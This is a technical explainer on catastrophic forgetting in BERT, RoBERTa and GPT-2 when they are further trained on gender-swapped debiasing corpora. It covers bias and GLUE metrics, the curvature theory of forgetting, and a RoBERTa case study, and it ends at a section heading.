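# Catastrophic forgetting in language models trained further on debiasing data, and its cost on GLUE and other benchmarks

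## How language models are debiased by further training, and how the damage is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned abilities when a neural network trains on new data. Any further training of a finished network can cause it, including debiasing, which tries to weaken stereotyped associations that a language model picks up from its training text, such as the one between "nurse" and "she". A common method is to train a finished model further on a small body of text in which "he" and "she" appear equally often in the same contexts. This alters the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, so it can damage both. Researchers check for damage by running general benchmarks before and after the further training, usually GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks.

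Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use three models: BERT (Google, 2018), RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). All three are tiny by 2026 standards, but their weights are public, and a university group can retrain the smaller versions on a single graphics card.

### Learning by predicting words

The three models acquire their abilities in a long first phase called pre-training, mainly by predicting words in ordinary text. To pre-train BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage and blanked out most of them. For each selected position, the model used the text on both sides to compute a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. After each batch of passages, the training program adjusted all the weights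 slightly to lower the loss. BERT was trained for a million such steps, with 256 passages in each, on a corpus of 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design and its training task of filling in missing words. They dropped a second task, in which BERT had to tell whether two passages belonged together, and increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. GPT-2, by contrast, predicts each word only from the words to its left. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had to allow for this difference when they scored all three models on the same bias test.

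A model trained to predict words learns stereotypes the same way it learns any other regularity in the text. Suppose that "she" fills the blank nine times out of ten in training sentences such as "The nurse said that ___ was tired", and "he" fills it otherwise. If the model gives "she" probability p and "he" probability 1 − p, its average loss is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. A model that gave each pronoun a probability of one half would have a higher loss on this text.

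Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, showed that such associations carry over into later tasks. They trained BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then had it compare "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" each with "A nurse is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The gap between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession in US labour statistics, at 0.56 for the large version of BERT.

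### The second phase and its debiasing corpus

The most direct way to debias a language model would be to balance the original training text and train a new model on it. Webster and colleagues did this for BERT, which took 36 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Training the released model for another 100,000 steps took three and a half hours on a cluster of the same size. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa for 100,000 steps in about a day on 1,024 graphics processors, and they trained their best model for 500,000 steps. Retraining also requires the original text, which outsiders may not have.

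Most developers therefore choose second-phase pre-training. They start from the released weights and continue the same word-prediction training on a debiasing corpus, which is text selected or edited to weaken the stereotype. The phase can be very short. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, ran 2,000 steps of 512 sequences each, about a million sequences in all, compared with 256 million in BERT's original pre-training. The second phase can overwrite what the model learned in the first, a risk that training from scratch on balanced text avoids.

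The usual way to build the corpus is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which needs a list of word pairs such as he/she, man/woman and king/queen. A program searches a source text, often Wikipedia, for sentences that contain a listed word, and replaces each listed word with its partner. In an example from Meade and colleagues, the program takes the sentence "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe" and writes a copy with "she" in place of "he", leaving "doctor" unchanged because it is not on the list.

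Developers can then train on both the original and the copy, which is called two-sided CDA, or on the copy alone, which is called one-sided CDA. Suppose the original has a hundred sentences about nurses, ninety with "she" and ten with "he". Two-sided CDA produces two hundred sentences with a hundred of each pronoun, so the best prediction for each is one half. One-sided CDA leaves a hundred sentences with the proportions reversed, ten with "she" and ninety with "he". A model that has already learned the original imbalance will move towards balance as it trains on these sentences, but if training goes on long enough, it will pass balance and learn the opposite stereotype. Webster and colleagues found that one-sided CDA in a second phase of training shifted their bias measures more than two-sided CDA did, but sometimes overshot, so that the correlation between gender and profession turned negative.

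Swapping takes more care when there are more than two groups. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) covers three religions and three racial groups. If a sentence mentions both a church and a mosque, the program must not turn both into synagogues, or replace one Christian word with a Jewish one and the next with a Muslim one. It therefore lists the consistent reassignments of the groups in the sentence and samples two of them. It also discards every sentence that mentions no group, whereas Webster and colleagues, in their two-sided version, copied such sentences into the corpus unchanged. This choice matters for forgetting because a corpus of only sentences about men and women, or about religions, is further from the original training text than one that keeps the rest of Wikipedia.

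Word lists also produce errors. The gender list that Meade and colleagues print pairs "her" with both "him" and "his". A program that only looks up words can't choose between them, and can turn "she lost her keys" into "he lost him keys". Their list for race includes "black", "white" and "asian", so a sentence about black ink may become one about Asian ink. Many swapped sentences are grammatical but false, since an encyclopedia is largely about real people. A model trained on the new corpus learns this bad grammar and these wrong facts, which could lower its scores for reasons that have little to do with forgetting.

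CDA also reduces bias less for words that are not on its list. Webster and colleagues had BERT fill in a blank in each test sentence and counted how many of the words it offered depended significantly on the gender of the person in the sentence. CDA with a list of gendered nouns cut the average count per sentence from 1.0 to 0.1 when the person was identified by such a noun ("the poetess"), but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when the sentence used a first name ("Maria"). Some of the effect does spread beyond the list. When they replaced only names beginning with A to M, choosing the new name's gender at random, the count for names from N to Z fell from 2.5 to 2.0. Meade and colleagues note that many of the debiasing techniques they tested cannot be used to reduce gender bias in languages with grammatical gender, such as French.

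### GLUE as a before-and-after test

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built the GLUE benchmark from nine existing datasets. They included some with little training data to favour models that already have general linguistic knowledge.

| Task | What the model must judge | Metric | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review sentence is positive or negative | accuracy | 67,000 |
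| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | accuracy and F1 | 3,700 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 7,000 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the site Quora mean the same | accuracy and F1 | 364,000 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or neither | accuracy | 393,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | accuracy | 105,000 |
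| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | accuracy | 2,500 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | accuracy | 634 |

F1 combines the fraction of pairs marked as equivalent that really are with the fraction of equivalent pairs that the model found. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and is usually multiplied by 100. A score of 60 on CoLA is therefore much better than 60% accuracy on RTE, where guessing gets about half the answers right.

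The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the task scores, so RTE, with 2,500 training examples, counts as much as MNLI, with 393,000. If a study leaves out WNLI, as many do, a ten-point drop on RTE alone lowers the average by 1.25 points. A drop of that size in a debiasing study may reflect broad damage or trouble on one small task, and readers can tell which only from the separate task scores.

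Many GLUE averages leave out WNLI because some of its sentences appear in both the training set and the development set (the public examples for checking a model) with opposite labels. A model that memorises the training examples therefore gets the matching development examples wrong. When Devlin and colleagues tested BERT, every trained system submitted to GLUE had scored below the 65.1% available on WNLI from always giving the more common answer, so they excluded the task from their own average. The large BERT model scores 82.1 without WNLI and 80.5 on the official leaderboard, which includes it. GLUE averages from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat WNLI the same way.

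A pre-trained model, debiased or not, cannot be scored on these tests directly, because it outputs probabilities for words and the tasks require labels such as "entailment". It first needs task fine-tuning. For each task, the experimenter takes a new copy of the model, adds a small output layer with one set of weights per label, and trains the whole network on that task's labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data. A GLUE score "after debiasing" therefore describes a model that has been trained again since debiasing, and fine-tuning may restore some of what debiasing removed. This is presumably most likely on MNLI or QQP, which have hundreds of thousands of examples. CoLA and RTE have far fewer, so they are more sensitive tests for forgetting.

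Scores on GLUE's smaller datasets are noisier. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the large BERT model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set. Liu and colleagues reported the median of five runs, and for their leaderboard entry they started fine-tuning on RTE, STS-B and MRPC from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. These differences in procedure can change a score even without debiasing. A fair comparison uses the same procedure for the original and debiased models, preferably with several runs of each.

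GLUE has been saturated for years, so it is no longer useful for comparing leading models. The top score rose from BERT's 80.5 in October 2018 to RoBERTa's 88.5 in July 2019. Debiasing researchers use GLUE only to compare a model with its own earlier state, which requires a model that started with enough ability for a loss to be measurable.

### Stereotype score, LM score and perplexity

The two most common tests of how well debiasing works both compare the probabilities a model assigns. StereoSet, by Nadeem and colleagues, has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, written by US crowdworkers. Each item has a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped one and a meaningless one. For "Our housekeeper is a ___", these are "Mexican", "American" and "round". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the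 anti-stereotyped one, and the target is 50. The language modelling (LM) score is the percentage on which it gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the meaningless one, and the ideal is 100.

The stereotype score can be seriously misleading when used alone. A model that picks its answers at random will choose the stereotyped option half the time and so score a perfect 50, even though it is useless as a language model. Meade and colleagues use this case to point out that debiasing can improve a stereotype score by making the model worse at language. A fall from 60 to 55 may mean that the association has weakened, or that the model has become worse at distinguishing the options. The LM score helps to separate the two explanations, because a random model also gets 50 on that measure, where 50 is a poor score.

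Published figures for the base version of RoBERTa may be a real example of a model appearing less biased when it scores worse at language modeling. On StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items, Nadeem and colleagues gave it an LM score of 71.9 and a stereotype score of 53.6, which would make it one of the least biased models they tested. Meade and colleagues later measured an LM score of 88.93 on the same kind of items, with stereotype scores of 66.32 for gender, 61.67 for race and 64.28 for religion. The results most likely differ because the two teams scored the model differently.

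To guard against this, Nadeem and colleagues combined the two numbers. With s for the stereotype score:

combined score = LM score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

The fraction is 1 when s is 50 and falls to 0 when the model always prefers the stereotype or always prefers its opposite. For the original BERT, Meade and colleagues report an LM score of 84.17 and a stereotype score of 60.28. Since 100 − 60.28 = 39.72 is the smaller share, the combined score is 84.17 × 39.72 / 50, or about 66.9. This calculation mixes two sets of items, because the LM score covers the whole StereoSet test and the stereotype score covers only its gender part. The random model gets 50 × 50 / 50 = 50, well below BERT.

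The formula detects a complete collapse, but it penalizes partial damage only lightly. Near BERT's scores, lowering the stereotype score by one point raises the combined score about as much as gaining two points of LM score. A debiased model with a stereotype score of exactly 50 would get a higher combined score than the original BERT even if its LM score had dropped from 84 to 67. In the StereoSet results, the smallest GPT-2 gets a better combined score than the largest (73.0 against 70.5), although its LM score is almost five points lower. It is safer to read the two components separately.

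The other common test is CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), which has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group, as in "people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same claim about people who live in mansions. The score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, and 50 is again ideal. CrowS-Pairs has no LM score because it has no meaningless option, so it cannot detect whether a model has started choosing at random. Nangia and colleagues thought debiasing might degrade a model's performance on ordinary text.

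CrowS-Pairs scores also depend on the scoring rule. Nangia and colleagues compare the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share, so that a common name like John gains no advantage over a rare one like Shaniqua. Meade and colleagues compare the probabilities of the words that differ, because other researchers had raised doubts about the original method. For the base version of BERT, the two rules give similar scores on gender (58.0 and 57.25) but different scores on religion (71.4 and 62.86). The subsets are also small. The gender subset has only 262 pairs, so a model choosing at random would score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of trials. A change of two or three points in the gender score is therefore weak evidence that a debiasing method works.

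These tests are noisy, and it is not always clear what they measure. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four bias benchmarks built from contrasting sentences and found that they often lack a clear statement of what they measure. A survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), adds that the short, isolated sentences of CrowS-Pairs cannot capture bias that depends on a longer context. The tests are still in use, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as a foundational work. Meade and colleagues suggest treating a high score as evidence of bias, but not treating a score of 50 as proof that a model is free of it.

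The last common measure, perplexity, takes no account of stereotypes and asks only how well a model predicts a sample of text. For GPT-2 it is computed from the probability that each word received, given the words before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | earlier words) )

Here N is the number of tokens (roughly, words). A perplexity of 30 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. BERT and RoBERTa predict a missing token from the text on both sides, so they have no such left-to-right probability. Researchers instead blank out one token at a time and average the results in the same way, which gives a pseudo-perplexity. The two measures are not comparable, so although Meade and colleagues measured 4.469 for BERT and 30.158 for GPT-2 on the same sample, this does not mean that BERT is seven times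 better. The result for a single model also depends on the set-up. Xie and Lukasiewicz, who fed BERT slightly shorter stretches of text, got 5.167.

Both teams took their sample from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and both built their debiasing corpora from Wikipedia. The second phase therefore trains the model further on the same kind of text that the perplexity test uses. In the study by Meade and colleagues, BERT's pseudo-perplexity improved from 4.469 to 4.096 after CDA, while its LM score on StereoSet fell by about one point.

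## Why training on a narrow corpus overwrites earlier learning

Catastrophic forgetting was known three decades before anyone tried to debias BERT. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 4 + 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones. After 10 rounds it was 1%, and after 15 it was zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then another also forget the first list, but gradually.

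McCloskey and Cohen traced catastrophic forgetting to the way a network spreads everything it learns across a single set of weights. This lets the network generalise to inputs it has never seen, but it also means that learning one thing disturbs the rest. Many of the early remedies that French reviews made different facts depend on different parts of the network, which sometimes made the network generalise less well.

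Another result from that period suggests that language models should be less prone to forgetting than the arithmetic network. In 1993 Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found that a network pre-trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain could later learn new items from that domain without catastrophic interference. The new items resembled what the network already handled, so they required little change. Language models are pre-trained in a similar way on far more data. Further training on ordinary English should therefore do little harm, and the risk should grow as the new text differs more from the pre-training text.

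### How new training raises the old loss

The training program adjusts the weights using a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on the current batch would change if each weight increased. During second-phase pre-training, every batch comes from the debiasing corpus, so the original text doesn't affect the gradient. A given weight may help the model both to choose between "he" and "she" and to form questions, which are rare in an encyclopedia. The program adjusts that weight to suit the pronouns, and if the change makes the model worse at questions, the new loss doesn't penalize it. Replay tries to prevent this by mixing earlier text into the batches, while weight penalties such as elastic weight consolidation discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier learning.

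Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the loss on the original text and on the debiasing corpus. A small step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_new, which changes the old loss by approximately

−η × (g_old · g_new)

If the dot product of the gradients on the old and new text is positive, a training step on the new text improves the model's predictions on both. If it is negative, a step that improves predictions on the new text makes predictions on the old text worse.

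Debiasing is meant to cause some of this conflict. When the probability of "she" in the nurse sentences falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average loss on those blanks in the original text rises from 0.33 to 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The harm comes when loss also rises on sentences in which gender plays no role.

After long pre-training the weights should be close to a minimum of the old loss, where g_old is nearly zero and the expression above says almost nothing. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, therefore take the next term of the Taylor expansion. If w is the vector of weights after the first training and d is the total change made by the second, then

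L_old(w + d) ≈ L_old(w) + d · g_old + ½ dᵀHd

When the gradient of the old loss, g_old, is close to zero, changing the weights by d raises that loss by about ½ dᵀHd. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. If λ is the largest curvature in any direction, the rise is at most about ½ λ‖d‖². The rise therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves in the direction they move.

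The approximation holds only for small changes to the weights. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), which uses a closely related matrix in place of H, gives an error on the order of the cube of the distance moved. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for larger moves, but argue that it is still useful because large networks behave well enough near a minimum. Developers also tend to stop pre-training a language model while its loss is still falling slowly, so g_old is small but not zero.

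### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its loss on the original text is ½(4a² + 0.04b²). Pre-training has left the weights at the minimum, (0, 0). The Hessian H of this loss is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.04, so the loss curves a hundred times more sharply along a than along b. The loss on the debiasing corpus is ½(a + b − 2)², which is zero wherever a + b = 2.

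The new gradient has the same value, a + b − 2, for both weights. Gradient descent therefore moves them by equal amounts and ends at (1, 1), where the old loss is ½(4 + 0.04) = 2.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows:

| Steps | a and b | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
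| limit | 1 | 0 | 2.02 |

On the first step the old gradient is zero, so the two gradients don't conflict. At (0.2, 0.2) the old gradient is (0.8, 0.008) and the new one is (−1.6, −1.6). Their dot product is about −1.3, and it stays negative for the rest of the run. The first three steps remove about three quarters of the new loss and cause about a quarter of the eventual increase in the old loss. The steps after step 10 lower the new loss by only 0.02 and raise the old loss by another 0.41.

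The change in a accounts for 2.00 of the 2.02 increase in the old loss. The point (0, 2) also reduces the loss on the debiasing corpus to zero and would raise the old loss by only 0.08, but gradient descent ends at (1, 1) because it is closer to the start. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) proves more generally that, when the quadratic approximation is accurate and each earlier task ended at a minimum, a model avoids forgetting only if its weights move in directions in which the old loss is flat.

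A real network has millions of weights, and its loss on the old task is nearly flat in most directions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the change in the weights during new training as random with respect to the curvature. Under that assumption, the weights would usually move little along the few steep directions, and the damage would fall far below the bound.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained image classifiers on one task and then another, and compared the change in the weights with the curvature of the old loss. Nearly 10% of the change lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old loss curved most sharply. As a result, the change did about a thousand times as much damage as random changes of the same size, which did almost none. The overlap persisted when the old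 task was to classify pictures and the new one was SST-2, the film-review task in GLUE. Early in the new training, the quadratic approximation tracked the rise in the old loss well, while the first-order term missed most of it.

Peng and colleagues argue that training leaves a deep network passing most of its signal through a small number of directions. The new gradients and the directions in which the old loss rises steeply both depend on these, so they overlap. The proof covers only simplified networks made of linear layers. If the result also holds for language models, a debiasing corpus can do harm without contradicting the original text, because training on any new text would tend to disturb the weights that matter most.

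### Model capacity

If a model has enough capacity for both old and new learning, some set of weights should suit both. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They pre-trained two small models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on about 17,000, and then trained both further on Spanish. To separate the effect of limited capacity from the effect of leaving the original data out of the loss, they added a penalty for changing predictions on text like the original. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

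The same team also varied model size and found that, among models with the same pre-training loss, the larger ones forgot less. Their interpretation is that a model can store only a few bits per weight (they cite estimates of 2 to 4), so once it is nearly full, it has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

By this reasoning, RoBERTa should have less spare capacity than BERT and be more vulnerable to forgetting, because it was trained on ten times as much text. This is an extrapolation, since Marek and colleagues studied models that predict text from left to right, most of them far smaller than BERT or RoBERTa.

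### Corpus size and distance from the original text

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pre-trained five GPT-2-style models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on general web text. They then continued the same word-prediction training on 12 narrower collections, including Wikipedia, legal documents, computer code and mathematics exercises, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each. They made 1,500 runs in all, including those in which they mixed in some of the original text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original web text.

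When the new training includes none of the original text, their formula is

rise in old loss = A × D^β / N^α + E

D is the number of tokens in the new corpus, N is the number of weights, and the four constants are fitted to each collection. The full formula predicts the loss on the old data after training to within about 0.5% on average. When the team fitted it only to smaller models and corpora, it predicted the results for larger ones to within 0.83%.

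The constants depend heavily on the kind of text. For Wikipedia, β is 0.10, so a corpus ten times larger multiplies the first term by only about 1.3. For mathematics exercises, which are much less like web text, β is 0.44 and the factor is about 2.8. Using a model with ten times as many weights divides the first term by about 3.4 for Wikipedia and 5.5 for mathematics.

For a model of 109 million weights, roughly the size of the smaller BERT, and 3 million tokens of new text, the formula gives a rise in loss on the original text of about 0.11 for Wikipedia and 0.37 for mathematics. These rises increase perplexity by about 11% and 45%. Forgetting in small models can be much worse. When trained further on scientific papers from arXiv, the smaller models lost up to 80% of their pre-training progress.

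The figure for Wikipedia, the usual source of debiasing corpora, suggests that using it as the source text should not by itself cause a large loss. But a gender-swapped corpus differs more from the original training text than ordinary Wikipedia does.

The formula is of limited use for predicting forgetting in a particular debiasing run, because β reflects the number of training steps as well as the amount of text. Bethune and colleagues stopped each run when the model did best on unseen text from the new collection, and larger collections took longer to reach that point. Loss on the old data rose throughout training, so a small debiasing corpus gives little protection against forgetting if the developer trains on it repeatedly.

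The constant E, about 0.05 for every collection, makes up almost half of the predicted rise for Wikipedia. The team attributes it to the learning rate. Pre-training ends with a very low rate, which settles the weights into a good position, and further training at a higher rate undoes some of this even if the text does not change. A debiased model can therefore get worse because of the learning rate, independently of the debiasing and the choice of corpus.

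### Learning rate, number of steps and variety

A model trained at a lower learning rate for a fixed number of steps also learns less, which makes it hard to compare forgetting across rates. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models to the same loss on English, and then at different rates to the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates in the second phase caused less forgetting of English but required more steps. Below a certain rate, lowering it further made training longer without further reducing forgetting.

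A high learning rate in the first phase instead made models forget less. This fits the quadratic approximation, since earlier work had found that high rates lead to flatter minima. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn. With settings that favour flat minima in both phases, their measure of forgetting was 1.61. It rose to 4.77 without those settings in the second phase, and to 12.45 without them in the first. Anyone who debiases a released model cannot change the first phase and can control only how far the weights move in the second.

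The evidence on curvature is more limited for language models. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) suggests curvature as a possible reason why models forgot more when they learned a safety task before a capability than in the opposite order. Each of its curvature estimates uses only 50 training examples.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, explain why the learning rate and the number of steps are not interchangeable. They pre-trained small models on an artificial language whose grammar gave each symbol six expansions, then continued training on text that used only three. The models quickly stopped producing the omitted expansions. But they could still interpret those expansions when they appeared in a passage, and lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

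A model's loss of the ability to produce the missing forms depends on the learning rate differently from its loss of the ability to interpret them. Training on the new text consistently pushes the model away from producing the forms. These pushes add up, so after t steps at learning rate η the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. The new text doesn't push consistently for or against interpreting the forms, so that ability erodes through random variation between batches. This variation partly cancels out and moves the weights a distance proportional to only η√t. Cutting the learning rate tenfold should therefore make the loss of production take ten times as many steps and the loss of interpretation a hundred times as many.

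Luo and colleagues confirmed both relationships at three learning rates. A developer who trains slowly and stops as soon as the model's behaviour has changed should therefore do less lasting damage than one who produces the same change quickly. This agrees with the result on English and Spanish.

The models also went on producing the missing expansions for longer when the new text kept more of the original ones. This is a reason to keep the ordinary sentences around the swapped ones in a debiasing corpus. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the experiment's artificial text only removed forms, whereas a gender-swapped corpus also adds new ones.

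### Larger models in practice

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 released models with the versions from which their developers had trained them. Among these, the Qwen models that Alibaba had trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics showed low to moderate forgetting across most areas of knowledge. Forgetting was greater in the mathematics models and smaller in the larger models.

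Larger models do not forget less under every training procedure. Harmon and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgetting grew with model size in one set of models that had learned a series of tasks in turn. Findings about size probably disagree because the training differed.

Harmon's team counted changes question by question because an average can hide them. If a model forgets 50 answers and learns 50 others, its score stays the same. But counting changes can overstate forgetting, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will move from right to wrong on a quarter of them by chance. The team therefore subtracted the number of changes expected from guessing. GLUE averages can also hide changes, and because most GLUE tasks offer only two answers, a count of changes on them would need the same correction.

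### Telling lost knowledge from hidden knowledge

A model can score lower after further training without having lost what it knew. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with lines of code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt partly solved the problem.

One way to check whether a model has really lost an ability is to retrain it briefly and see how fast the ability returns. Psychologists have used this test on people since the 19th century, and Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to neural networks in 1989. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly. French notes that later work found cases in which networks did not relearn quickly.

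Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pre-trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At the start of the stage, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions.

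To test whether the model still stored the facts, the team retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so any correct answers had to come from what the model still stored. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150, and to 96% for the model at the end of the new training. Most of the collapse in accuracy therefore came from losing the ability to answer the questions, and very little came from losing the facts.

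Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also used invented biographies and found that lost knowledge can return without retraining on old material. When the answers to the new facts all came from one part of the vocabulary, recall of old facts whose answers lay outside that part collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined without recovering again. When the new answers were spread across the vocabulary, recall of old facts only declined slowly and steadily.

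The collapse happened because training on such similar answers shifted the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction. This made the new answers more likely for every question but left the differences between the old facts mostly intact. When the researchers subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared. The later decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which subtracting the shift could not repair.

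A corpus with a gendered word in every sentence might produce a milder shift of this kind, although the correct answers for most blanks would still be ordinary words. Palit and colleagues did not test debiasing.

Hidden knowledge can also be lost if training continues. Luo and colleagues pre-trained a model on English and French and then trained it further on English alone. The model stopped writing in French long before step 100, but it recovered the language immediately if they reintroduced French at that stage. After about step 100, its internal representations of French began to deteriorate, and relearning became much harder. They found the same pattern with English and Turkish, but in larger models trained on code it appeared only in some cases. The step count applies to one small model at one learning rate, so it is not a safe limit for debiasing BERT.

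Fine-tuning on a GLUE task before the test can also restore hidden knowledge, so a lower GLUE score suggests that knowledge is lost rather than hidden. The LM score and perplexity involve no retraining, so they can fall in either case. If a debiased model does worse even on MNLI, which has a very large training set, it has probably lost something useful for the task. A drop on RTE is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning may be too brief to restore an ability the model still has.

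## RoBERTa trained on gender-swapped Wikipedia: a large fall on GLUE

In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021; final version at ACL 2023), Fatemi, Xing and colleagues trained the base version of RoBERTa further on gender-swapped sentences from Wikipedia to reduce gender bias. They updated every weight, and the model's average score on eight GLUE tasks fell from 86.5 to 80.2. Most of the loss came from two small tasks, CoLA and RTE. They used this all-parameter training as a baseline for their own remedy, GEEP, which trains only new word vectors for the names of professions.

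### The corpus and the training run

The team built the debiasing corpus from English Wikipedia sentences that mention at least one profession from an existing list of stereotyped professions, such as "nurse". They swapped the gendered words in each sentence and kept both versions, which is called two-sided CDA. The corpus was 6.1 GB (an appendix gives 7.1 GB), compared with the 160 GB of text used to pre-train RoBERTa.

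They took the approach from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which used gender-swapped text to debias programs that work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Together with debiased word vectors and anonymised names, the swapped text cut one program's accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 27.2 points to 2.1 on the harder half of the test. The program's score on ordinary text fell only from 67.2 to 66.5. But Zhao and colleagues retrained their programs on the original and swapped text together, so the swapped text could not overwrite what the programs had learned from the original.

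Fatemi and colleagues trained RoBERTa for 100,000 steps, each on 256 sequences of up to 128 tokens, with a learning rate of 0.00001. That is at most 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.16% of the roughly 2 trillion that RoBERTa processed in pre-training. The learning rate was only one sixtieth of the peak rate that Liu and colleagues used to pre-train the same model. But the run was long for a debiasing experiment, covering about 25 times as many sequences as the second phase that Meade and colleagues ran.

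### Where the points went

The team then fine-tuned the original and debiased models on every GLUE task except WNLI. For each task, they tried several learning rates and ran each one five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They averaged the five development-set results for each learning rate and reported the best average. *Taking Notes on the Fly Helps Language Pre-training* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2020) describes the same procedure in almost the same words, with five learning rates.

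| Task | Original RoBERTa | After debiasing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.7 | 87.2 | −0.5 |
| QNLI | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.0 |
| QQP | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 |
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 94.7 | −0.7 |
| CoLA | 64.1 | 38.9 | −25.2 |
| MRPC | 91.4 | 88.8 | −2.6 |
| RTE | 78.4 | 60.2 | −18.2 |
| STS-B | 90.7 | 88.3 | −2.4 |
| Average | 86.5 | 80.2 | −6.3 |

CoLA and RTE account for 43.4 of the 50.1 points lost across the eight tasks, or 87%. The other six tasks lost an average of 1.1 points each. The baseline is sound because the original model's scores are all within 1.2 points of those that Liu and colleagues published for it.

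After debiasing, the RTE score falls from 78.4 to 60.2, not far above guessing. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), the RTE development set has only 277 items, and always giving the more common answer would get 52.7% of them right. The fall is equivalent to about 50 items.

The fall on CoLA looks larger than it would if measured as accuracy, because CoLA uses the Matthews correlation while most of the other tasks use accuracy. In the CoLA development set, 69.1% of the sentences have the more common label. If a model predicts each label as often as it occurs, a Matthews score of 64.1 corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%, and a score of 38.9 to about 74%. Measured as accuracy, the loss on CoLA would be about 11 points instead of 25, and the GLUE average would fall by about 4.5 points instead of 6.3. The loss is still serious, since always predicting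 the more common label would score 69%.

### Why the small tasks fell furthest

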